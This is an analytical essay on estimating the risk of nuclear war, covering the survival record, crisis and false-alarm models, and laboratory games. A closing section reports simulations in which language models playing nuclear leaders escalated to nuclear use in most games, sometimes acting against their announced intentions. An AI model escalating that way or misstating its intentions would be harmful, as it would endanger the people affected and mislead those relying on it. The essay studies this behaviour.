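War between two nuclear states became possible in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. If the yearly risk of nuclear war has been a constant p since then, the chance of getting through 77 years without one is (1−p)⁷⁷.

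| Constant yearly risk | Chance of 77 years without nuclear war |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 2% | 21% |
| 5% | 2% |
| 10% | 0.03% |

If the risk of nuclear war were 5% a year, eighty years without one would be very unlikely. The usual statistical test rejects annual rates above about 3.8%, because they give the record less than a 5% chance of happening. The record does little to distinguish between rates below that. It is only about twice as likely at 0.01% as at 1%, and it would take roughly 300 years without nuclear war to favour the lower rate by 20 to 1.

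Turning these figures into an estimate requires a prior, a set of beliefs about the hazard held before looking at the record. Bayes's theorem multiplies the prior weight on each possible hazard by the chance of seeing the record if that hazard were the true one, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose someone in 1949 thought that hazards of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 2% and 5% a year were equally likely, so that the expected hazard was 1.6%. After 77 years without nuclear war, the weights are 38%, 35%, 18%, 8% and 1%, and the expected hazard is 0.4%.

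The estimated annual probability of nuclear war depends on the prior. If every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the estimate after 77 years is 1.3%. Jeffreys's prior, a common default that puts extra weight on very low and very high values, gives 0.6%. If the probability is equally likely to lie in each tenfold range between one in a million and one, the estimate is 0.14%. All three priors are meant to assume as little as possible, but the highest estimate is about nine times the lowest.

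Survival is even weaker evidence about whether the hazard is falling. A hazard that started at 4% a year in 1949 and fell by 5% each year would have given a 45% chance of 77 years without nuclear war, almost the same as a constant hazard of 1% a year. But the falling hazard would now be below 0.1% a year, and the chance of nuclear war in the next century would be about 1.5%, compared with 63% under the constant hazard.

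### Estimates from crises

Since no crisis has led to nuclear war, most estimates break the path to war into steps, some of which have happened. Hellman's 2008 model has four: an event that could set off a crisis like the one over Cuba, the crisis itself, the use of a nuclear weapon, and full-scale war. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) sets out his inputs. Hellman counted three initiating events in about 50 years, or 0.06 a year, and one of the three became a crisis. He had no historical record for the last two steps, so he gave each a probability of 10% to 50%. Multiplying the yearly rate of initiating events by the probabilities of the three later steps gives a hazard between 0.02% and 0.5% a year.

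Baum and colleagues point out that the early steps are uncertain too. Hellman's three events were the Cuban missile crisis, President Reagan's threat to blockade Cuba again, and NATO's plan for missile defences in Eastern Europe. With slightly different luck, there could have been one such event or five.

Hellman later replaced the chain with a rougher argument. He thinks a hazard of 10% a year is too high to fit the long peace, and 0.1% is too low because it would let current policies continue for about a thousand years before war became likely. In that time there would be about fifteen crises like the Cuban missile crisis, and at least one would probably end in war. He therefore estimates the hazard at 1% a year to the nearest order of magnitude, meaning anything from a third of a percent to 3%.

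His lower limit is weaker than it looks. If each of the fifteen crises carried a 6.6% risk, the chance that at least one would end in war is about 64%, which is what a hazard of 0.1% a year implies. For such crises alone to produce a hazard of 1%, two in three would have to end in war. Even Kennedy's estimate of between one in three and one in two gives only 0.5% to 0.8% a year. The 16% from the corrected model of the Cuban crisis gives 0.24%, and the 1% that Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, thought likely gives 0.015%. Lesser crises and false alarms would have to account for the rest of Hellman's 1%.

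In *Time to Nuclear Armageddon*, Graves (2019) counts two incidents that could have led to nuclear war, the Cuban missile crisis and a Soviet false alarm in 1983. He estimates that such incidents happen every 57 years on average and that each has a roughly 30% to 60% chance of leading to war. He reports an 11% chance of nuclear war in 40 years, but his estimates appear to imply about 27%.

Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, averages Kennedy's and Bundy's estimates of the chance of war over Cuba and gets 21%. He lowers this to 7.5% because that crisis ended without war, as did others that he thinks were together about as dangerous. He then adds the risk of war by accident or false alarm and the risk that a conventional war would turn nuclear. The total is 61% for the 44 years of the Cold War, or 2.1% a year. When he halves or doubles all ten of his main assumptions, the total ranges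 from 16% to 95%.

A long peace is weak evidence of deterrence, as Lundgren's analysis of conventional war shows. Before 1945, wars among most of the great powers broke out at a rate of about 2.5% a year. At that rate, there was a 19% chance of 66 years without one even if nuclear weapons deterred nobody. Lundgren's best estimate is that nuclear weapons prevented 65% of general wars, but his 95% interval runs from 0.5% to 99.9%.

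### Estimates from false alarms

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) covers only wars in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. In the American system, a signal from one sensor leads to a Missile Display Conference. If a second kind of sensor confirms the signal, officers call a Threat Assessment Conference. If they are highly confident that the attack is real, they call a Missile Attack Conference to brief the president.

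Between 1977 and 1983, the United States held about 1,000 conferences at the lowest level and six at the middle level. No American alarm is known to have reached the top level. A Russian alarm reached it in 1995, when President Boris Yeltsin had to consider whether a scientific rocket from Norway was an American missile.

The chance that a leader would launch is the hardest number to estimate. Barrett and colleagues start from a prior in which every probability is equally likely. With the Norwegian rocket as the only case, this would put the average chance of a launch at one in three, an estimate that comes almost entirely from the prior. They acknowledge that the shortcomings of their approach may be most obvious here.

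Running the model 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs gives a median hazard of 0.9% a year and a mean of 2%, with the middle 90% of results between 0.02% and 7%. If leaders would believe a false alarm only during a crisis, the median falls to 0.3%. It also falls to 0.3% if both countries keep their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which would give leaders more time to check an alarm.

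In this model, reducing false alarms helps less than one might expect, because having fewer harmless alarms on record raises the estimated chance that the next alarm will reach the president. This comes from the statistical method, and real warning systems need not behave this way.

Baum and colleagues tried to cover every route to nuclear war, and found 14. Six begin with a real threat (a crisis, a proxy war or a direct war) that escalates intentionally or inadvertently. The other eight begin with a false belief that a nuclear attack is under way. The total hazard is the rate of real threats multiplied by the chance that one leads to a first strike, plus the rate of false beliefs multiplied by the chance that one leads to a launch. A crisis can raise both rates and both chances at once.

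They collected 60 historical incidents but did not estimate the hazard, because doing so "would require considerable guesswork". They also reject the simplest estimate, one nuclear war in the 72 years from 1945, because that war was the Second World War, when only one country had the bomb and it did not have to fear retaliation. Declining to give a number is reasonable for their purpose, but anyone choosing a policy still has to act on some estimate. Graves argues that refusing to speculate in practice means treating the risk as negligible.

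### What forecasters expect

Another approach is to ask people to estimate the risk. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The experts' median was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%, according to PR Newswire's *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* An online summary of the paper gives the public's estimate as 10%. Spread evenly over the period, the yearly risk is about 0.24% for the experts, 0.05% for the superforecasters and 0.5% for the public.

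Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within a few years. It is unclear whether their skill carries over to an event that has never happened, and the next two decades are unlikely to show who was right. If no catastrophe happens by 2045, the evidence will favour the superforecasters over the experts by a ratio of only 0.99 to 0.95.

Newer warnings contain little new data. In Scientific American's *Nuclear war may keep humanity from finding a ‘theory of everything’* (2026), Gross says he raised older expert estimates of the risk of nuclear war from 1% to 2% a year because arms control treaties have lapsed, more countries have or want nuclear weapons, and Russia is at war in Ukraine. He and two other Nobel laureates repeated the warning in July, according to Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Renewed Warning* (2026).

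In October 2026, a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* named nuclear war followed by famine as one of two threats that could cause human extinction this century. Anderson (2026) reports in *Is The World Ending?* that the commission's odds of catastrophe come from a 2022 forecasting tournament.

The last column of the table shows how likely 77 years of peace would have been if each rate had applied throughout.

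| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly risk | Chance of 77 years of peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman, 2008 chain | Full-scale war after a crisis like Cuba | 0.02% to 0.5% | 98% to 68% |
| Hellman, later | Major nuclear war from any cause | About 1% | 46% |
| Barrett and colleagues, median | US–Russian war after a false alarm | 0.9% | 50% |
| Lundgren | Nuclear war during the Cold War | 2.1% | 20% |
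| Williams and colleagues, experts | At least 10 million deaths by 2045 | 0.24% | 83% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | At least 10 million deaths by 2045 | 0.05% | 96% |
| Gross | Nuclear war at present | 2% | 21% |

The record does not rule out any of these rates, although the highest is about a hundred times the lowest. It is an especially poor test of Gross's figure, because he thinks the risk reached 2% a year only recently. Even at that rate, there is a 90% chance of getting through five years without a nuclear war.

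### Danger or working safeguards

Much of the disagreement is about how to interpret near misses. Baum and colleagues cite Lewis and colleagues (2014), who argue that many incidents came quite close to nuclear war, and Tertrais (2017), who argues that no incident since 1945 has come that close.

Counting the alarms does not settle how likely nuclear war is, because each harmless alarm shows both that alarms happen and that the safeguards caught one. Suppose we don't know how reliable the safeguards are, and we estimate the chance that the next alarm gets through as 1/(n + 2) after n harmless ones. One alarm in 77 years then implies a hazard of 0.4% a year, ten imply 1.1%, and a hundred imply only 1.3%.

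How far each incident went toward disaster matters more. Hellman compares nuclear deterrence to the supersonic airliner Concorde, which had no fatal accidents until one crashed in July 2000. A tyre burst, the debris pierced a fuel tank, and the leaking fuel caught fire. An engineer could have seen the danger before the crash, because Concorde's tyres had already been failing 10 to 100 times as often as other airliners' tyres, and more than a tenth of those failures had pierced a tank.

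This is the best argument for studying near misses, but it is harder to apply to nuclear war. Engineers could use other aircraft to estimate how often leaking fuel catches fire, but there is no similar record of leaders deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons. Hellman puts the chance that the Soviet submarine near Cuba would have fired its nuclear torpedo at about 25%, partly because one of the two officers involved wanted to use it. Two officers are a very small sample, and Baum and colleagues note that in some accounts the submarine never came close to firing.

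The most influential case in Lundgren's calculation is the false alarm of September 1983. Stanislav Petrov was the Soviet officer on duty at a warning centre when a satellite system reported five American missiles. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, though he had no hard evidence. He later said he had a "funny feeling" in his gut, and that an American attack with only five missiles made no sense.

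Lundgren counts this as the one time that a side mistook a mishap for an attack, because he thinks Soviet procedures required Petrov to report it as real. Without the incident, his estimate of the risk of war by mishap during the Cold War falls from 35% to 15%. But Petrov didn't make that mistake, so one could equally count the incident as a success for human judgement. Which interpretation is better depends on what other officers in his position would have done, and on whether Soviet leaders would have launched in response to a warning from a system that was only months old.

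How reassuring an incident is depends on what stopped it. The American alarms that ended at the lowest level are good evidence for the safeguards, because the rule requiring a second kind of sensor exists to catch them. The incident on 27 October 1962 is much less reassuring. An American spy plane got lost over the Arctic and flew into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters tried to intercept it, while American fighters armed with nuclear missiles took off to protect it. The individual pilots' discipline was the only remaining control on those missiles. The two groups of fighters never met, but no safeguard kept them apart.

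Safeguards that work in calm periods may also fail in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues report that American warning officers gave intelligence about rising tensions as much weight as a satellite or radar. In a crisis, a false signal from one sensor could therefore produce a high-confidence warning. Lundgren estimates the risk of nuclear war at 14% for the Cuban missile crisis and 37% for a hypothetical similar crisis after the mid-1970s, when both sides were under more pressure to launch on warning. No such crisis happened in those years of the Cold War, so the safeguards remain untested under that combination of crisis and pressure.

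### Survivors can only observe survival

If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be here to record it. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* illustrates the problem with a simple model. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) supposes that a past catastrophe had a probability P of happening, and that humans had a probability Q of surviving it. Given that humans exist now, the probability that it happened is

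PQ / (PQ + 1 − P)

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, this is about 9%. Survivors who judged the danger by traces of past catastrophes would greatly underestimate it. If nobody could survive a catastrophe, observers would find no traces of one, however high P was. Ćirković and colleagues called this bias the "anthropic shadow" in 2010, and Baum and colleagues cite their work as a reason to think the risk of nuclear war is higher than the record suggests.

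Taken to its limit, the argument implies that the long peace is no evidence about the hazard. Anyone alive today would see a past without a fatal war, however high the hazard was. The person who expected a hazard of 1.6% in 1949 should then still expect 1.6%, rather than 0.4%.

One reply is that nuclear war would probably leave survivors. In one of Lundgren's scenarios, war and the famine that follows kill 80% of people. With that death toll, the share of everyone left alive who would look back on 77 years of peace is 81% at a constant hazard of 1% a year, and 9% at 5%. The figures in the first table were 46% and 2%, so peace is weaker evidence here, but it is still strong evidence against high hazards.

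The anthropic shadow is also doubtful when war kills everyone. If 500 worlds each have a 0.01% chance of such a war every year and another 500 have a 5% chance, about 496 of the safer worlds and 10 of the dangerous ones will still have people in them after 77 years. A survivor who doesn't know which kind of world this is should think it is probably one of the safer ones. The philosopher John Leslie made a similar point with a man who faces a firing squad and finds that every shot has missed. The man has good reason to suspect that the shooters missed on purpose, even though he couldn't have observed any other outcome.

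Someone born in 1940 was alive before the danger began, and could have worked out in 1949 how likely peace was at each level of annual risk. For that person, survival is ordinary evidence about the risk. It would be strange if a grandchild with the same information had to reach a different conclusion. This argument does not rely on bets placed across many worlds, to which a defender of the anthropic shadow can object that there is only one world and that dead worlds contain nobody to bet.

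The anthropic shadow also hides few crises unless each one is very deadly. If crises happen at random and each has a 5% chance of killing everyone, surviving worlds will have had on average only 5% fewer crises than the true rate implies.

Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom looked for evidence that this kind of selection could not distort. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, they use the Earth's formation date to argue that cosmic disasters sterilise a habitable planet at most about once in a billion years. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that, under Tegmark and Bostrom's own assumptions, when an observer's planet formed does not depend on the rate of disasters, so the formation date cannot be used to estimate that rate.

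*Apocalypse Now?* (2016) uses a different kind of reasoning about observers, the doomsday argument, to conclude that the risk of global catastrophe exceeds 0.2% a year. In this argument, people treat their own place in the order of all human births as random. They are then unlikely to be among the very first, which limits how many more people there will probably be. Because the limit is on births rather than years, a falling birth rate would weaken the conclusion about annual risk. The argument also uses no information about nuclear weapons, so it can't show how much of the risk comes from them.

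### How to tell whether the hazard is falling

The evidence on whether the risk of nuclear war has risen or fallen is mixed. American forces went on high alert in 1962, 1973 and 2001, and neither of the later alerts came in a crisis as dangerous as the Cuban crisis of 1962. This suggests that the worst crises have become rarer. But in Lundgren's model, the risk of a mishap outside crises rises about 27-fold after the mid-1970s because of the pressure to launch on warning. Graves adds that the number of nuclear states grew from five in 1970 to nine, and doubts any model in which the risk is constant or falling. Nine states form 36 pairs, compared with one pair in 1949, though most of those pairs have no serious quarrel.

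A trend could show up in counts of earlier steps on the path to war long before it showed up in counts of wars. The United States held more than 140 low-level missile conferences a year between 1977 and 1983, so if that rate halved, the change would be noticeable within a year. Middle-level conferences happened less than once a year, so a halving would take about 20 years to notice. Crises on the scale of the Cuban missile crisis are so rare that no trend in them could be clear within a lifetime.

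The American and Canadian command that runs the warning system has not released its false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s. Current figures would be most useful if they showed how far each alarm escalated, how long officers took to resolve it and whether it came during a crisis. A count alone could mislead, because better sensors may produce more false alarms but make them easier to dismiss.

Historians would need to record how far each crisis escalated and what stopped it. A decline in the number of crises would be good news only if the remaining ones did not become more dangerous. War games could provide evidence about the steps toward nuclear war that have never happened. In 2018 the head of US Strategic Command, General John Hyten, described a game that ended in global nuclear war, and Hellman wants governments to declassify more war game results. If repeated games with similar starting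 points ended in nuclear use less often over the years, that would suggest the hazard is falling, provided officers behave in games roughly as leaders would in a real crisis.

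## How people and AI models play these games

Chicken with death has one equilibrium in which the players eventually crash and others in which they never do. Theory alone does not show which one real players would reach. Experiments can help, although participants risk at most a little money.

### Chicken and the stag hunt in the laboratory

In an experiment published by John Duffy and Nick Feltovich in 2010, people playing chicken came close to the mixed equilibrium when they kept changing opponents and could not talk to them. Some players also received private recommendations, as in a correlated equilibrium. They followed these only if doing so was in their interest and paid better than the equilibria they could have reached without recommendations.

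Governments that have faced each other for decades can learn from each other, as fixed partners in a game can. In the 1960s Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah had pairs of students play chicken hundreds of times, with between 3 and 40 points lost in a crash. Pairs yielded more often when the crash penalty was larger, as the theory predicts. Fixed partners in games of this kind also often take turns winning, at least when that scores better than yielding together. With the chicken payoffs used so far, taking turns scores no better than yielding together and, like the coin toss, works badly when players make mistakes.

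People do worse in the stag hunt than one might expect from a game in which both players gain most by cooperating. Russell Cooper and colleagues ran a version in 1992 in which the safe choice always paid 800 points, and the risky one paid 1,000 if both players chose it and nothing otherwise. A player should therefore take the risk only if the partner is more than 80% likely to do the same. Players changed partners every round. In the second half of the sessions, both players chose the safe option in 160 of 165 pairings, and in no pairing did both choose the risky one.

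Talking changed this almost completely, even though nobody had to keep a promise.

| Communication before each round | Pairs that reached the better outcome |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| One player announces a choice | 53% |
| Both players announce a choice | 91% |

The same team had found a different pattern in 1989, in a game where the players had to make different choices and each wanted the larger share. Letting one player announce a choice raised the success rate from less than half to 95%. Letting both announce at once raised it much less, because both tended to claim the larger share. If this carries over to states, a hotline on which both sides declare their intentions should help two frightened governments more than two that are each waiting for the other to back down.

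The number of players matters too. In 1990 John Van Huyck and colleagues reported an experiment in which 107 people played a stag hunt in groups of 14 to 16. Each player chose one of seven levels of effort, and everyone's payoff depended on the lowest level anyone chose. In the first round 31% chose the highest level, but by the tenth 72% chose the lowest. When two people played together repeatedly, 12 of 14 pairs settled on the highest level. Peace may therefore be harder to keep among nine nuclear states than between two.

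Fear alone can also make people attack. Nobuhiro Mifune, Toshio Yamagishi and Dora Simunovic tested this in 2013 with a game in which two players each have 1,500 yen and a button. Pressing it costs the player 100 yen, costs the other player 1,000, and disables the other's button. Nobody can profit by pressing against a peaceful partner, but a player who expects an attack saves 900 yen by pressing first, so pressing makes sense if the chance of an attack is above 10%. Players pressed much more often when both had a working button than when only they did, so most attacks seem to have come from fear rather than spite.

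### When a group can lose everything

The laboratory game closest to a shared catastrophe comes from research on climate change. In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues gave €40 to each student in 30 groups of six. In each of ten rounds, a student could put €0, €2 or €4 into the group's common account. If the account held at least €120 at the end, everyone kept what they had left. If it held less, there was a fixed probability that everyone in the group would lose all their remaining money.

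| Chance of losing everything if the group misses the target | Expected value of never contributing, if the group fails | Value of contributing a fair share, if the group succeeds | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

The failures in the last two rows are easy to understand, because success was worth no more than failure. In the first row, success was worth five times as much as failure, but half the groups still failed, most of them narrowly.

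Those students knew what the target was. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg later ran a similar game with groups of ten who could discuss targets and pledges in advance. Most groups avoided catastrophe when they knew the exact threshold, but catastrophe was almost certain when they knew only its range. Uncertainty about the severity of the catastrophe made little difference. This is discouraging for races to develop dangerous technologies, where nobody knows the threshold.

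### A race between companies

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a race directly. They recruited people online, paired them to play companies developing a technology, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. The points for each round were as follows.

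| Points for the row player | Other side safe | Other side unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, which makes nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

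Unsafe development brings 1.4 more points in any round, whatever the other side does. Two unsafe players even earn more per round than two safe ones, so a single round isn't a prisoner's dilemma. The danger appears only when the risk is added up over the whole race. Two players who are always safe tie and expect 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 points each. If both are always unsafe, they also tie, and with a maximum risk of m each expects

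(1 − m)(50 + 9 × 2) = 68(1 − m)

This is less than 59 when m is above 9/68, or about 13%. Above that point, a choice that benefits a player in every round leaves both players worse off at the end.

If players could only be always safe or always unsafe, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma when the maximum risk was between 13% and 51%, and a stag hunt when it was between 51% and 92%. In the 60% group, safety would then be the better bet only if the rival were less than 32% likely to be unsafe. In the 90% group, that threshold would be 97%.

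Players hardly reacted to this difference.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe choices after the first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted safer play in the 90% group than in the 60% group but found no difference. People who took bigger gambles in a separate task did not choose unsafe development more often either. Even in the 90% group, some unsafe play was sensible, though not more than half the time, because a player who chose unsafe once in nine rounds could overtake an always-safe rival at a 10% risk of a setback.

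The two riskier groups made unsafe choices less often, but this may not be due to the higher risk. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference between the groups is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

Players seem to have responded more to their rival's last move than to the risk. Among players who had chosen safe in the previous round, the odds of switching to unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had chosen unsafe. However, some pairs may have been more reckless than others throughout, which would also produce this pattern. In the analysis planned before the experiment, which accounts for such differences, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the effect just missed statistical significance.

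The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, depends on what the players had just chosen. If both had chosen safe, each step a player was behind raised their odds of choosing unsafe by about a third. That result is barely significant, and it isn't significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first choice. Among players who had just chosen unsafe, those who were behind were slightly less likely to do so again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

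The game also differs importantly from the AI races in the theoretical models because only a winner could suffer a setback. In the 90% group, a player facing an always-unsafe rival did better by staying half a step behind and losing than by drawing level. In an AI race, losing would not protect anyone from a rival whose AI destroys everyone.

### Petrov Day

Since 2019 LessWrong, a discussion forum with many users who worry about AI, has marked the anniversary of Stanislav Petrov's 1983 decision by giving users the power to do some damage, which in most years meant taking down the site's front page for a day. LessWrong's *Petrov Day* page lists the events from 2019 to 2024.

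| Year | Who could launch | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 125 chosen users | Nobody launched |
| 2020 | 270 chosen users | One user took down the front page |
| 2021 | 100 users of LessWrong and 100 of the EA Forum, each able to take down the other site | Nobody launched |
| 2022 | Anonymous users, with more of them admitted as the day went on | At least two people pressed the button |
| 2023 | Users told that their view had lost a poll | Several overrode the result |
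| 2024 | Ten "generals" on two sides | Nobody launched |

In 2020 each user had a personal launch code, so that everyone would know who had used it, according to *Honoring Petrov Day on LessWrong, in 2020* (2020). The user who entered his code had received and believed a message from an account posing as the site's administrators, which said that the site would go down unless enough people entered their codes. One launch among the 395 code-holders of the first two years is a rate of about a quarter of a percent per person. At that rate, a group of 200 has a 40% chance of at least one launch in a day, even though almost every member can be trusted.

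The 200 users of 2021 did better than that, in a game where each site could retaliate for an hour after an attack. But *Petrov Day Retrospective* (2021) counts the year as a failure because the organisers had not found 200 people who wanted to take part in the ritual.

The outcome was different that year in a Facebook group, where launching could bring a reward. The organiser promised $100 each to two charities. If someone "nuked" one of them and nobody nuked the other within 20 minutes, the surviving charity would get $300. People launched ten attacks and called off nine. Three times, someone counterattacked and promised to cancel if the attacker did the same, which worked each time. The last attacker struck shortly before midnight and said he was going to bed, and nobody retaliated.

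In 2022 users could press the button anonymously, and it gradually became available to those with less karma, the points that LessWrong users earn from other people's votes. A bug let someone with no karma press it early, and a more established user pressed it later. *Petrov Day Retrospective 2022* (2022) describes betting markets on the outcome, which could have given anyone who bet on a launch a reason to cause one.

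The next year's event began with a poll about which virtue the day should celebrate, and *Petrov Day Retrospective, 2023* (2023) reports 252 replies. Some people then got a message saying that their choice was in the minority but that they could impose it on everyone by clicking a link. Arnold (2024) recalls in *2024 Petrov Day Retrospective* that the first person to click had voted for avoiding actions that make the end of civilisation more likely.

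The 2024 game was the most like a nuclear standoff. Each side had five generals, any of whom could launch alone, and one officer. Only the officer saw the missile warnings, which were unreliable. Under the rules in *The 2024 Petrov Day Scenario* (2024), every general gained 100 karma if nobody launched, and generals on a losing side lost 300. Arnold says the organisers deliberately tilted the incentives toward launching. The generals responded by publicly promising to tell the other side if anyone on their own side fired, which would have made it harder to strike without being punished.

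There was still a close call early on, when an unrelated bug took the site down and the warning officers missed one round of reports. During the outage, one of them asked a moderator to report an attack for him if the number of missiles was above a certain level, which gave about a 40% chance of a false alarm. The organisers did not know about his request when they decided not to count that round.

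These games are poor evidence about how often people would choose to launch. The organisers mostly picked people they trusted, in a community that celebrates not launching, and the worst outcome was a day or two without a web page. The games are more useful as examples of how restraint fails even when nearly everyone wants it. It failed because of a deceptive message, a software bug and anonymity, none of which appears in a game's payoff table.

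### AI models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. There were 30 possible actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told it was an accident.

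At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games escalated to threats of a strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases an accident escalated a very aggressive choice by GPT-5.2 to all-out war.

Threats seldom worked. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions, including threats and strikes, for which he could see the opponent's next move. The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of them, and after 18% of those in which a side used a weapon. No model used any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly.

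In chicken, a credible threat should make the other side yield. The models in Payne's simulation behaved more like Russell's statesmen, who would rather die than lose face. The design of the game may explain why. A side could apparently win by launching, since Gemini was destroyed in both of the games in which GPT-5.2's choices ended in all-out war. The models could lose only the game, so they had little reason to fear nuclear war more than defeat, and the simulation was therefore not really a game of chicken.

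The instructions also affected how the models played. Some scenarios included a warning that the model's opportunity might not come again, and Claude quoted this line when explaining why it had to press its advantage. Payne's instructions also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and willing to take risks.

The effect of deadlines fits the theory of repeated games better. Nine games had no deadline and twelve did.

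| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that its opponents began to ignore it. In games with a deadline, it used nuclear weapons every time, often near the end. A player who holds back for the sake of later rounds has no reason to do so in a round known to be the last. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, such as one about the survival of a regime, and so cannot fully separate their effect from that of the scenario.

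The same scenario could also end very differently depending on who played it. In a crisis over an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini reached the threat of strategic attack in a 16-turn game. We would expect such differences in a game with several equilibria, but with only one game per pairing, they could also be due to chance.

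### The same kind of model, asked once

A much larger test produced less alarming results. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, with real countries as the decision-makers. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, answered every version of every question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force.

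The eight models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers. They chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Telling a model that the survival of the country it was advising was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the rate of nuclear answers significantly for three of the eight, by 4 to 8 percentage points. The rate varied more with the country, averaging 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States.

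Nuclear use is much rarer in the benchmark than in Payne's games, where it is nearly universal, partly because his games involve repeated decisions. They lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, it would occur at least once in 47% of such games. For it to occur in 95% of them, the chance would have to be about 9% per decision. That is still several times the benchmark's rate, and the rest of the gap presumably comes from the rivalry, the deadlines, the accidents and the prize for winning.

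The benchmark has the opposite weakness. A single question has no next round and no rival who reacts, so it cannot show whether a model would keep a promise or forgive a mistake. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a small sample of questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and in all 14 they proposed conditional cooperation. The original options had left out this kind of strategy, which sustains restraint in repeated games.

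The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of the questions a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. To a rival, such a model would look like a player using a mixed strategy. But in a mixed equilibrium, players become less likely to stand firm as a crash becomes worse, and a model whose randomness comes from how it generates text may not.

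### Compared with people in war games

Neither test included people. The most direct comparison is a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, who gave language models and national-security experts the same scenario of a crisis between the United States and China. Payne cites the study as evidence that models can be more aggressive than experts, as do Jensen and colleagues. But the scenario had no nuclear options, so the study cannot show whether people would have used nuclear weapons less often than Payne's models did.

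Officials playing war games during the Cold War were usually very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Schelling could not provoke either of his teams into using them in 1961, and Reid Pauly later found similar reluctance in other declassified American games from the period. But the game that General Hyten described in 2018 ended in global nuclear war. Like the models, the officials knew that nobody would die. If they were still more restrained than the models, they may have been influenced by habits and fears from their real jobs, or worried about what their colleagues would think.

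The results also depend on what the organisers want to learn. A game meant to test war plans may have to reach a war, whereas Schelling's were meant to explore how a crisis might develop. Jensen and colleagues suggest giving their scenarios to human experts. For a fair comparison with Payne's results, the experts would also have to play his game to the end, with the same instructions, accidents and deadlines.
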